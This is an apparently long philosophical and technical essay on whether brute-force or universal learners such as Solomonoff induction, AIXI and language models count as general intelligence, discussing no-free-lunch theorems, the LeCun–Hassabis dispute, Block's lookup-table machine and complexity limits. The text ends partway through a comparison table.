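A network can have this kind of universality without being trained. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) took a set of 1,857 text-rewriting rules that together can carry out any computation. They found a prompt that made the language model Llama 4 apply every rule correctly, so by feeding the model's output back to it they could in principle run any program. They then did the same with untrained networks whose weights were random. They did train a code to translate the rules' symbols into inputs and the outputs back into symbols, so the result depended partly on that code. Even so, an untrained network can represent every computable rule, given unlimited memory for its text. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a network easier to program but doesn't increase the range of computations it can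 perform.

Training sometimes finds a general solution. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to run programs in a small Turing-complete language. It got every step right on human-written programs that were not in its training data, including some that ran up to 60 times longer than those it was trained on. It needed outside help to manage its working text and was limited by the amount of text it could process at once. It was also given the program to run, whereas a learner has to work out the program from its results.

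### Training a network on random programs

At Google DeepMind, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) brought the two lines of research together in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They reasoned that a network trained on the output of random programs might learn to predict as Solomonoff induction does. In the ideal case this follows mathematically, because random programs print each sequence with the probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to it, and a network with the lowest possible average error on those sequences must make the same predictions.

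In practice, Grau-Moya and colleagues ran each random program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of its output. They trained several types of network, each in three sizes, and larger ones predicted better. In a separate test on sequences from random suffix trees, the largest transformer matched context-tree weighting, which is the best possible predictor for such data. Transformers trained on the random programs also did somewhat better than chance on tasks they had not been trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

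*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) repeated the finding that such networks can predict new kinds of data without further training, and that they improve with size. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model trained only on artificial data had to predict Wikipedia text in six languages, including English, Hindi and Korean. At first it did no better than random guessing, which requires eight bits per byte. After a million bytes, roughly two novels' worth of English, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language, with no change to its weights. The same model learned to count from examples, but it had trouble comparing numbers of similar size. After 8,192 examples of which of two three-digit numbers is larger, it was right 97% of the time when one was twice the other but only 68% of the time when they were close, even though comparing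 the digits from left to right always gives the correct answer.

A small average error can also hide very large errors in particular environments. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose average loss, measured over the data the ideal predictor expects, is η bits above the minimum. Averaged over environments according to their weights, its extra squared error is at most about η. In a single environment whose shortest program is K bits long, however, the extra error can reach the order of η · 2^K. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 30, the extra error can be about a million, while the ideal predictor's own error is of the order of 30. This is possible because an environment with a tiny weight hardly ever appears in training, so bad predictions there barely affect the average. The theorem shows that such a predictor is possible, not that trained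 networks behave this badly. Still, it means that good average scores cannot establish that a network has kept the ideal predictor's guarantee for every computable pattern. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects on similar grounds to treating language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction, because good prediction is compatible with weighting programs by their length but also with many other methods.

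### Learning a new rule from the prompt

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is the closest thing in current AI to the ability in premise 2, because the same system can go from one new problem to another within minutes.

It is not obvious why in-context learning works for tasks that were absent from training, since a model trained on 16 tasks minimises its training error by treating any new set of examples as one of those 16. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues, from a simple model of fitting straight-line relationships, that the ability to learn new tasks appears partway through training, before the learner has finished memorising its training tasks. The variety of those tasks matters too. In *When can in-context learning generalize out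 of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions from a limited region of the possible ones. When the region was small, the networks could learn new functions only from inside it, but once it was large enough, they could learn any linear function of a given size. Those functions are still a small subset of the computable ones.

Tests of large language models show that the ability is broad but unreliable. In 2025 Hua, Wong and colleagues, in *InductionBench*, found that the best models of the time struggled to infer rules from even the simplest classes of text transformations. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models trained to reason at length did worse than ordinary ones at working out hidden rules in four games. Those models are now old, but experiments from 2026 found related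 weaknesses:

- *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compared models with an ideal learner that had considered billions of short programs. Open models changed their predictions in roughly the right way as examples came in, but on harder tasks they needed far more examples than the ideal learner.
- In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models often succeeded without being able to identify the rule, apparently by copying from earlier examples. They succeeded more often than people who understood the rule equally poorly.
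- *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) showed models a series of random steps through an unfamiliar set of linked items and then asked them to use the layout. Some leading models managed when the items formed a line, but failed when they formed a grid. Most could describe the grid reasonably well if asked.
- *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) set the same 80 programming problems in common and in very obscure languages. The top models solved all of them in Python, but the best score in any obscure language was 11.2%.

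The *HERO'S JOURNEY* result complicates the others, because a model can answer correctly without having learned the rule. The programming result may partly reflect a lack of practice, since a person who knew only Python would also do badly at first in a language designed to be confusing. Newer models may well do better on all four tests. Still, a language model can learn from examples in far more areas than MC-AIXI-CTW could, and usually from far fewer examples. For many kinds of rule, it satisfies premise 2 in the strongest sense, which is learning within a practical budget. Nobody has shown this for every computable rule, or even for every short one.

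### Natural selection

Natural selection is the oldest general search. Organisms vary, those that leave more descendants become more common, and the process repeats. This process produced both wings and eyes without being specific to either. Each new variant starts from a design that already works, so the search is not quite brute force. But mutations occur without regard to what would help, and evolution took more than three billion years to get from the first cells to human beings.

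The computer scientist Leslie Valiant models evolution as a restricted kind of learning in which the only feedback is how well each variant performs overall. In his model, some very simple rules cannot evolve in any practical number of generations. One such rule depends on whether an odd number of switches in an unknown group are on. Changing a guess about which switches are in the group brings no sign of progress until the guess is exactly right.

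Few people seriously call natural selection intelligent, although the biochemist Leslie Orgel liked to say that evolution is cleverer than you are. The usual objection is that it has no foresight and doesn't represent any goal. Anyone who accepts premise 3 couldn't easily exclude it for slowness alone. A defender of crude AGI could accept natural selection as another example, or add planning to the definition, which would also exclude pure predictors such as Solomonoff induction.

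Natural selection also differs from the brains it produced, since a person can learn a card game in an afternoon and natural selection cannot learn one at all. Similarly, neural network training is a slow, generic search, but the network it produces may learn quickly from a prompt. The abilities of what a search produces do not show that the search itself is intelligent, so anyone who calls a training procedure a crude AGI needs a better reason than the trained network's abilities.

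## Whether any learner is general without a choice of tasks

Every learner described so far handles some patterns far better than others. MC-AIXI-CTW cannot learn the bell with lengthening silences, and language models program much better in Python than in obscure languages. The no-free-lunch theorems show that some such imbalance is unavoidable, and people often cite them as proof that general intelligence is impossible.

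### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published the version for learning in 1996. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and M possible labels, and a learner sees the correct labels for some of the inputs. Its error is the share of the remaining inputs that it labels wrongly. Wolpert showed that all learners have the same average error if every possible rule for labeling the inputs counts equally. That average is 1 − 1/M, or ½ with two labels, which is no better than random guessing.

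The four kinds of papaya from the first section are enough to prove a small case. There are 16 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. The learner has tried soft yellow, soft green and hard green papayas, and has to predict whether hard yellow ones are tasty. The three tastings have eight possible outcomes, and each leaves exactly two rules, one under which hard yellow papayas are tasty and one under which they aren't. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right under one of these rules and wrong under the other, so every learner is right for 8 of the 16 rules. With N kinds of fruit, of which the learner has tried m, 2^(N−m) rules remain, and any given untried kind is tasty under exactly half of them.

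Learners can still differ in which eight rules they get right. Six of the 16 rules use at most one feature: everything is tasty, nothing is, only yellow ones are, only green ones, only soft ones or only hard ones.

| Learner | Right for the 6 rules with at most one feature | Right for the other 10 | Right for all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers rules with at most one feature | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Predicts whichever label was more common | 2 | 6 | 8 |
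| Predicts the opposite of the first learner | 0 | 8 | 8 |

If taste depends on at most one feature, the first learner is always right and the third is always wrong. The theorem rules out a learner that is better on average when all possible rules are weighted equally, but a learner can still be better in a world where some rules are more common than others.

Equal weights are also a much stronger assumption than they seem. They are equivalent to assuming that someone chose each label by tossing a coin, so seeing a thousand labels doesn't help predict the next one. Real fruit is more predictable because ripening changes its colour, firmness and taste together. A machine that outperformed every scientist in every field would not contradict the theorem, because no field of science consists of predicting coin tosses.

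Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take the theorem to show that no definition of AGI can feasibly cover everything computable. They restate it in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides a finite supply among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a different argument, and it works only if the tasks have little in common. Someone who learns arithmetic once can use it in both accounting and navigation. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but note that it can do harm when they compete for the same capacity.

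### Simplicity as a reply

Defenders of universal learners have a more precise answer than "the world has structure". Solomonoff's predictor, which gives more weight to shorter programs, makes a limited number of mistakes on every sequence that a program can generate. That guarantee holds for each sequence separately, so it doesn't depend on an average. The no-free-lunch average weights all sequences equally, which gives the patterns that a universal learner is meant to find a total weight of zero. There are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, and an endless series of coin tosses has zero probability of matching the output of any of them.

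The counter-reply is that anyone who weights patterns by simplicity has already chosen the tasks, both by picking a reference machine, which determines what counts as simple, and by deciding to care most about simple patterns. If the shortest program for driving a car through a city has a million bits, its starting weight is 2^(−1,000,000), and being unable to drive at all would barely change a learner's weighted average score.

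No program can avoid the choice by covering every computable pattern, either. For any program that always guesses the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by setting each bit to the opposite of what the program predicts from the earlier bits. The program then gets every bit wrong, while random guesses would be right about half the time. The sequence is computable and not especially complicated, because another program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each guess. A learner we can run may therefore have every computable rule in its hypothesis class and still never settle on some of them. Solomonoff's ideal predictor avoids this only because it is incomputable, so the same construction applied to it gives a sequence that no program can generate.

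*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, calls such results uninteresting because an intelligence only has to perform well in most environments. But "most" also depends on how environments are weighted, and if every possible sequence counts equally, most have no pattern to find.

The counter-reply is right that a choice remains, but some choices are much less restrictive than others. A simplicity weighting leaves out no computable pattern, whereas a list of human jobs leaves out nearly all of them. "General" is like "tall", which means little without a comparison group, such as children or basketball players. The theorem rules out a learner that is general without a choice of tasks, so anyone who claims that a crude AGI exists has to say which tasks, or which weighting of them, they mean.

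### LeCun and Hassabis on human beings

Two researchers argued publicly in December 2025 about whether people are general. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode released on 15 December. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he objected that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

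Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X on 22 December that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He considers human brains and today's large AI models approximate examples of such systems. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. Hassabis found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

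LeCun answered at greater length in the paper he co-wrote with Goldfeder and colleagues. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence in Hassabis's sense to mean adapting to any computable task, given time and resources. They deny that people can do either. Even if a brain could in principle carry out any computation, they argue, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of possible problems, and people feel general only because they cannot perceive their blind spots. By this standard even Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only for a human being, not objectively.

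A rough count for vision shows how small a fraction of possible tasks a brain could learn. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different images. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as spotting a cat, is one way of labelling all those images, and there are 2 to the power 2^1,000,000 ways. Suppose the brain has 10¹⁴ connections between neurons and stores 32 bits in each, which is probably generous. It then holds at most 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. To be able to learn any of these labellings, it would need 2^1,000,000 bits, a number with 301,030 digits. The brain would have too little memory even if the nerve had only 52 fibres.

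LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that nothing finite is universal, which Hassabis had already granted. No computer could store an arbitrary labelling either, so the count doesn't show that people are specialised compared with some other possible machine. Nearly all the labellings are also patternless, with no description much shorter than a complete list of images and answers. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes a similar argument, that people would be hopeless at predicting a complicated computer program picked at random. One commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do it.

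Chess is better evidence for LeCun, because it is a definite task that machines perform better than humans. So are route planning and solving equations, which he mentioned when he repeated his view in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. These examples show that human abilities are uneven. Whether such uneven abilities can still be general depends partly on how much weight chess should have.

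Hassabis's definition has the opposite problem. Suppose the list-following learner from the first section has a list that pairs every possible program with every time limit of a simple form, such as the square or cube of the input's length. If the data rule out the wrong candidates, this brute-force search will learn any rule that a program can calculate within one of those limits, which probably includes every pattern people have ever used. The search would take far too long to be practical, but Hassabis's clause allows "enough time". No program can learn everything computable, as the reversed predictions show, so brains and AI models can meet the clause only in a looser sense, and brute-force search meets it in that sense too.

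Hassabis probably wouldn't accept brute-force search as a general intelligence, because his own examples suggest that he values wide learning with limited time and energy. People invented chess, science and aircraft within a few thousand years, using brains that run on about 20 watts. A brute-force search given the same resources would have produced none of them. His clause about unlimited time and memory adds nothing to this evidence. He and LeCun disagree much more about the word "general" than about what people can do. LeCun doesn't deny that people adapt widely. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that around the time of Google's 2026 developer conference, LeCun was still describing real intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training.

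### AGI as a relation between an agent and its tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, responds to this kind of dispute by building the choice of tasks into the definition. He doesn't ask whether an agent A is an AGI but whether the following statement is true:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

T is the set of admissible tasks, and μ is the probability distribution over them. Π scores the agent's performance on a task, usually from 0 to 1. B is the budget for computation, memory, examples, elapsed time and outside tools. Majumdar argues that "A is an AGI" is neither true nor false unless all four are specified, much as "Leeds is north" is incomplete without a reference point.

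An agent then has to satisfy nine conditions. Breadth requires it to reach a set score θ on nearly all tasks drawn from μ:

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is the task drawn and δ is the tolerated failure rate. If θ is 0.7 and δ is 0.05, the agent must score at least 0.7 on 95% of tasks. Three more conditions concern learning and combining skills:

- Adaptivity requires the agent to become competent at a new task after limited practice.
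- Transfer requires experience of earlier tasks to raise its average score on new ones.
- Compositionality requires an agent that can do two tasks separately to manage them in combination, without an explosive increase in resources.

The remaining five are robustness to small changes in a task, the ability to work from high-level goals, gains from using tools, accurate confidence in its own success, and respect for constraints such as safety rules.

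A brute-force search, which learns very slowly, fails the breadth condition on a realistic budget, though it might pass on a vast one. But a search that starts afresh on every task gains nothing from earlier tasks, so it fails the transfer condition on any budget. Calling it a crude AGI would require dropping that condition or giving the program a memory.

Two of the conditions exclude agents that perform too well. Tools must raise the agent's average score by a fixed amount, and scores cannot exceed 1, so an agent that does almost everything perfectly without tools would not qualify. The transfer condition likewise excludes an agent that performs perfectly from the start. The definition also places no requirement on μ, the distribution of tasks, so a chess program has breadth if every task drawn is a game of chess. Majumdar intends the breadth condition to exclude such specialists, but it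 does so only if somebody first chooses a varied distribution, and that choice supplies most of the meaning of "general".

Two of the several theorems Majumdar goes on to prove are correct but follow almost immediately from the set-up. One states that an agent can be an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. To prove it, he takes a task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, and gives all the probability first to one and then to the other. The other theorem states that an agent's lowest possible average score, over all ways of weighting the tasks, is its score on its worst task. This follows because the lowest weighted average of any set of numbers is the smallest number in the set.

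A third result is a known bound from learning theory. Suppose an agent practises on n tasks drawn from μ, and let I measure how much information about those particular tasks it retains. The expected difference between its average score on them and its average over the whole distribution is then at most

√(2I / n)

If I is 100 and n is 20,000, the difference is at most 0.1. The less the agent retains about the particular tasks, the better its practice scores predict its scores on new ones. Majumdar concludes the reverse, that when I is small, good practice scores cannot reliably show broad transfer. The bound doesn't support that, and it doesn't limit how much transfer is possible.

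The more striking theorems have gaps. For example, Majumdar's proof does not establish his claim that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can make an agent lose its AGI status. The proof moves more than δ of the probability, where δ is the tolerated failure rate, onto a task that the agent fails. If δ is 5% and the agent currently fails 1% of the time, no change that moves less than 4% of the probability can break the breadth condition. An arbitrarily small change can break it only if the agent's failure rate is already at the limit.

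His proof that no agent can be robust to every kind of disturbance assumes that the agent may never do worse, although his own definition tolerates a small share of failures. He also argues that no finite number of test tasks can establish whether an agent is an AGI when the task distribution is unknown. His proof compares a distribution on which the agent succeeds with one in which a task it fails comes up more often than the tolerance allows. But if the agent never fails under the first and fails 6% of the time under the second, 100 test tasks will reveal at least one failure under the second 99.8% of the time. It is true that no fixed number of tests can reliably distinguish a failure rate just below the limit from one just above it, but this weaker claim applies to any test of a failure rate, not only to tests for AGI.

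Finally, Majumdar claims that no program, including the agent itself, can correctly decide for every agent whether it is an AGI. He presents this as his most decisive result and bases it on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. But Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever, while Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget. If there are finitely many tasks and the scores are computable, a tester can run the agent on every task and add up the results. With infinitely many tasks, an exact decision may be impossible, but a random sample would still give a good estimate. This casts doubt on his conclusion that self-improvement schemes are ill-posed if they depend on such a check.

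The definition is still useful, because under it anyone who announces an AGI, or a crude AGI, has to state the tasks, their weights, the scoring and the budget. Forecasts of AGI can be specified in the same way, so Majumdar goes too far when he calls them "category errors". For example, a forecaster could choose the jobs that people did in 2025, weight them by hours worked and set a budget equal to the wages. That forecast would have a definite meaning even if it turned out to be wrong.

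### Adaptability in place of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the term AGI and have researchers aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. The measure is how fast it acquires these skills, not whether it already has them, so a brute-force learner would rank near the bottom.

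They arrive at this by sorting existing definitions by whether a system must perform tasks or only learn them, and by which tasks count: all possible tasks, all important ones, all those that humans can do, or only the important ones that humans can do. A good definition must be feasible and consistent, and must let people measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as infeasible with finite resources, and definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, because human abilities are not general. They also reject OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, because a tester would need an ever-growing list of tasks.

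SAI avoids the second objection by not using the word "general", but it doesn't fully avoid the third. Learning speed also has to be measured on particular tasks, and a system may learn games quickly and languages slowly, so somebody must decide which tasks to include and how to average the results. The definition admits tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", a term Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined, saying that their argument doesn't depend on it. Their case against AGI may not depend on it, but deciding whether a given system is an SAI would.

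They also argue that specialists will outperform general systems in practice. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was designed and trained for that one problem, and they doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it. They distinguish this from the older idea that programmers should build in expert knowledge. As computing power grows, a protein program may need less built-in knowledge of proteins, but they think it will still benefit from working only on proteins.

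This argument concerns the best possible performance on one task, which is not what most people mean by generality. A family doctor is more general than a heart surgeon, despite being worse at heart surgery. The breadth required for SAI is in slight tension with the case for specialists, because a single system that can learn to outperform people at anything they do would be more general than any person. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that such a system might consist of many specialised parts.

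### General intelligence as many narrow methods

Perhaps no single method is general, and what looks like general intelligence is a collection of narrow methods with some way of choosing among them. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory forum post, contrasts the compact hypothesis, that some single methods work efficiently across real-world problems, with the ensemble hypothesis, that efficient general methods are always combinations of narrow ones, either ready-made or generated as needed. Both hypotheses specify efficiency because even random search eventually solves any problem with finitely many possible answers. The post classifies AIXI as an ensemble despite its short formula, because AIXI combines the predictions of countless separate programs.

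Combining specialists is easy when they all answer the same question. The weighted majority algorithm, which a commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* brings up, gives every expert one vote at the start. In each round it picks the answer with the most votes, then halves the vote of every expert who was wrong. If the best of N experts makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most about 2.41 · (m + log₂ N). With 1,000 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 48, even though it starts with no information about which experts are reliable.

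Combining specialists in different subjects is much harder. Another comment gives the example of Columbus, who had to divide his time between courting royal patrons, inspecting ships and testing the crew while planning his expedition. Separate experts could advise him on each, but somebody still had to balance their advice. The post illustrates the difficulty with invented numbers. It scores an AI from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies the three scores to get its power. A social specialist with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, while an all-rounder with 10 in each has 1,000. If joining the social specialist to a spatial one produced scores of 21, 21 and 5, the combination would have a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. The example doesn't show that real combinations lose this much.

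The human brain provides evidence on both sides. Damage to one region can leave an adult able to recognise objects but not to tell faces apart, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. Both findings suggest specialised machinery. But in people born blind, the region that normally handles vision can take over reading braille, which suggests a more general ability to learn. People have also become chemical engineers and programmers, although evolution cannot have prepared specialised machinery for either job. One commenter suggests that the closest thing to a general module in the brain may be one that acquires skills by building specialised modules.

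If that is right, an ensemble doesn't remove the need to choose tasks. A fixed collection of specialists is general only over the subjects its members cover. A collection that can add new members needs a learner to build them, and that learner has its own inductive bias, so it can build some specialists easily and others not at all.

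## Whether intelligence requires computing within practical limits

Premise 3 of the argument for a crude AGI is that being slow or weak does not remove an ability. This is easy to accept for ordinary slowness, but universal learners are far slower than that. Levin search could need 40,000 years to find a 100-bit program. Philosophers have long argued over a similarly extreme case, a machine that converses sensibly but needs more memory than the universe could hold.

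### Block's conversation machine

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person or machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which it is. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block considered every conversation that people could type in an hour, which is a finite number because English has finitely many words. He imagined a large team of programmers picking out every conversation in which one party's lines are sensible, perhaps by deciding what a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would say, and storing these conversations in a machine.

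When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on.

Even a short conversation would require an enormous table. With only the 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible strings of 1,000 characters, which is about a minute's talk. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but English carries roughly one bit of information per character, which suggests about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible texts. If the judge types half the characters, a table that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say still needs about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, replies.

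Block concluded that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Yet the machine can respond sensibly to whatever the judge types, so intelligence must be more than the capacity to respond sensibly. In Block's view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours, but he thought some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, were too simple to count.

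Block did not think the size of the table mattered. He estimated that an hour-long test would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, but argued that his machine only had to be logically possible because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

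### A limit on memory

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) agrees that the table is unintelligent and that Block is right in principle, but argues that a Turing test can rule out such a table in practice. He adds a condition to the definition Block attacked. The agent must respond sensibly without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so it effectively cannot memorise the answers.

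Block objected that a condition on a machine's inner workings is not purely about behaviour. Shieber replies that a judge can check this particular condition from outside, in two steps.

The first step is statistical. Suppose the judge holds k conversations drawn at random from all possible ones, and the machine responds sensibly in at least 75% of them. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of this result would be below e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The judge can therefore be almost certain that the machine could have handled a large share of the conversations that never took place. A table would need stored replies for all the conversations in that share too.

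The second step uses physics to show that no table could be big enough. Shieber divides space into cells about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the smallest scale at which he thinks anything could store a bit. That allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. He puts the volume of the universe at no more than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, which gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and rounds this up generously to 10²⁰⁰. Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2⁶⁷⁰, a table that size could cover only about 670 characters of English, or less than a minute of talk. If the capacity were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would still be about 800 words.

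In *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, a supplement to a later paper, Shieber (2014) works out how the longest test a lookup table could pass depends on the radius of its storage and how densely it holds information.

Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that his tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that, according to current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, whatever its matter is made of. This is a good reply to the suggestion but not to Block's main point, which needs only logical possibility. Shieber accepts this, and says he has defended the Turing test only against Block's argument and that another argument might defeat the test.

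His condition is less useful for excluding a crude AGI, because it limits memory and a brute-force program search needs very little memory. The search can track its place in a list of 100-bit programs with a 100-bit counter, and it can reuse the same memory for each program it tries. The search would take too long to be practical, so excluding it requires a separate limit on computing time, which a judge could at least measure from outside.

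### When cost grows exponentially

Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that some differences in the resources that computations require are so large that they amount to differences in kind. Reading every possible 400-page book, for example, is a different kind of task from reading one. A smaller difference, such as whether a calculation takes 10 seconds or 20, may concern only engineers.

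Complexity theory, the study of the resources computations need, makes this exact by describing how those needs grow with the size of the problem, n. An algorithm is polynomial if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and exponential if the number grows like 2ⁿ. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while searching for a proof of n bits by trying every string takes about 2ⁿ. When n is 10, the multiplication takes about 100 steps and the search about 1,024. When n is 100, the multiplication takes about 10,000 steps and the search more than 10³⁰.

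Aaronson gives a good reason to draw the line between polynomial and exponential time. Smaller differences in speed depend too much on technology and on details of the machine. The distinction between computable and incomputable is too coarse, because it puts a proof that takes a minute to find in the same category as one that would take longer than the universe will last. Whether a problem takes polynomial or exponential time hardly depends on the machine. Changing how a computer stores its data may reduce n² steps to n, but it won't reduce 2ⁿ to n². Quantum computers may be an exception for some problems.

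Aaronson also finds the distinction in ordinary talk about knowledge. The largest known prime number in 2011 was 2^43,112,609 − 1. Mathematicians could have described a larger one as "the first prime after that". This description fits exactly one number, and a simple program is guaranteed to find it, but nobody would have said that this prime was known. Aaronson suggests that the difference is whether we have an efficient method for producing the digits. Similarly, knowing Spanish seems to mean being able to answer a wide range of questions in a reasonable time.

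This counts against premise 3, because a person who owns a program guaranteed to find the answer eventually does not yet know the answer. That guarantee may not mean the program can learn, either.

The distinction between polynomial and exponential time is imperfect. An algorithm that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be exponential, but far faster in practice than one that took n^10,000. Aaronson defends the distinction partly by arguing that real algorithms seldom have such extreme running times. He is cautious about applying it to minds. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. Some critics replied that this seems plausible only if we imagine something like a giant lookup table, because a compact, efficient program would need abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting,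 but declines to say whether efficiency could make the difference between having a mind and lacking one.

### Wang's definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) includes practical limits in his definition of intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the reason for this restriction. Every real system has finite hardware, which limits how much data it can hold and how fast it can process it. The system also cannot control what happens around it, when a new goal comes up, or how soon it must act.

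AIXI meets only half of Wang's definition. It starts with too little knowledge, since it has to learn which environment it is in, but it assumes unlimited computation. It is therefore not intelligent at all by this definition, although it has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's scale. AIXItl has a finite computation budget but assumes that the environment pauses while it runs every accepted program, so it doesn't face a shortage of time either.

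A program search that has to stop early is a less clear case. It can cope by acting on the best candidate found so far, but it doesn't change its method to suit the time available. Wang thinks intelligence is a matter of degree, so he could perhaps say such a search is very slightly intelligent.

Wang bases these verdicts on a working definition of intelligence, which sets a goal for research. He distinguishes this from a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word. He asks that working definitions be exact, simple, fruitful for research and close to common usage. Someone who calls AIXI intelligent is therefore rejecting Wang's research goal, but not necessarily misusing the word.

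Practical limits have long appeared in the field's definitions of intelligence, though. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, described general intelligent action as appropriate and adaptive behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity". Gubrud's 1997 definition of advanced AGI also required machines to match the brain's speed.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, praises his definition but suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. This matters for crude AGI because a system could divide its limited time sensibly and still solve almost nothing.

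### The case of the slowed-down mind

The best argument for premise 3 is a thought experiment in which everything in a woman's brain and body happens a million times more slowly than normal, while someone keeps her safe and fed. A reply that would normally take one second takes her nearly 12 days, and one of her days lasts about 2,700 years. But she would eventually write the same letters, make the same jokes and prove the same theorems as she would have at normal speed. If she returned to normal speed, she wouldn't need to learn anything new. It is hard to believe that she had no intelligence while she was slowed down.

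Slowness is also relative. Creatures that lived a million times faster than we do would find us as slow as we find her, but we would not accept that this means we can't think.

The argument applies to machines too. The same program may run thousands of times faster on a new computer than on an old one. If intelligence required a minimum speed, a program could become intelligent when its owner bought a better processor, even though its code had not changed. The minimum would also be arbitrary, because nobody could explain why a mind that takes 12 days to reply is intelligent and one that takes 13 is not.

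Everyday language also distinguishes having an ability from using it. Block points out that a paralysed person may still have the capacity to respond sensibly but lack the means to use it. He is similarly relaxed about speed, and imagines a test that allows twelve hours between question and answer. Legg and Hutter's environments set no time limit on the agent's responses.

If a millionfold slowdown leaves intelligence intact, a defender of crude AGI can ask why a slowdown by a factor of 10²⁰ should destroy it. There seems to be no point between the two at which a mind would disappear. On this view, the brute-force learner differs from the slowed-down woman only in how slow it is.

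### Speed, growth and method

Comparing the woman with an exhaustive program search and Block's table shows where this last step goes wrong.

| | Time | Memory | Effect of doubling the length of the problem | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
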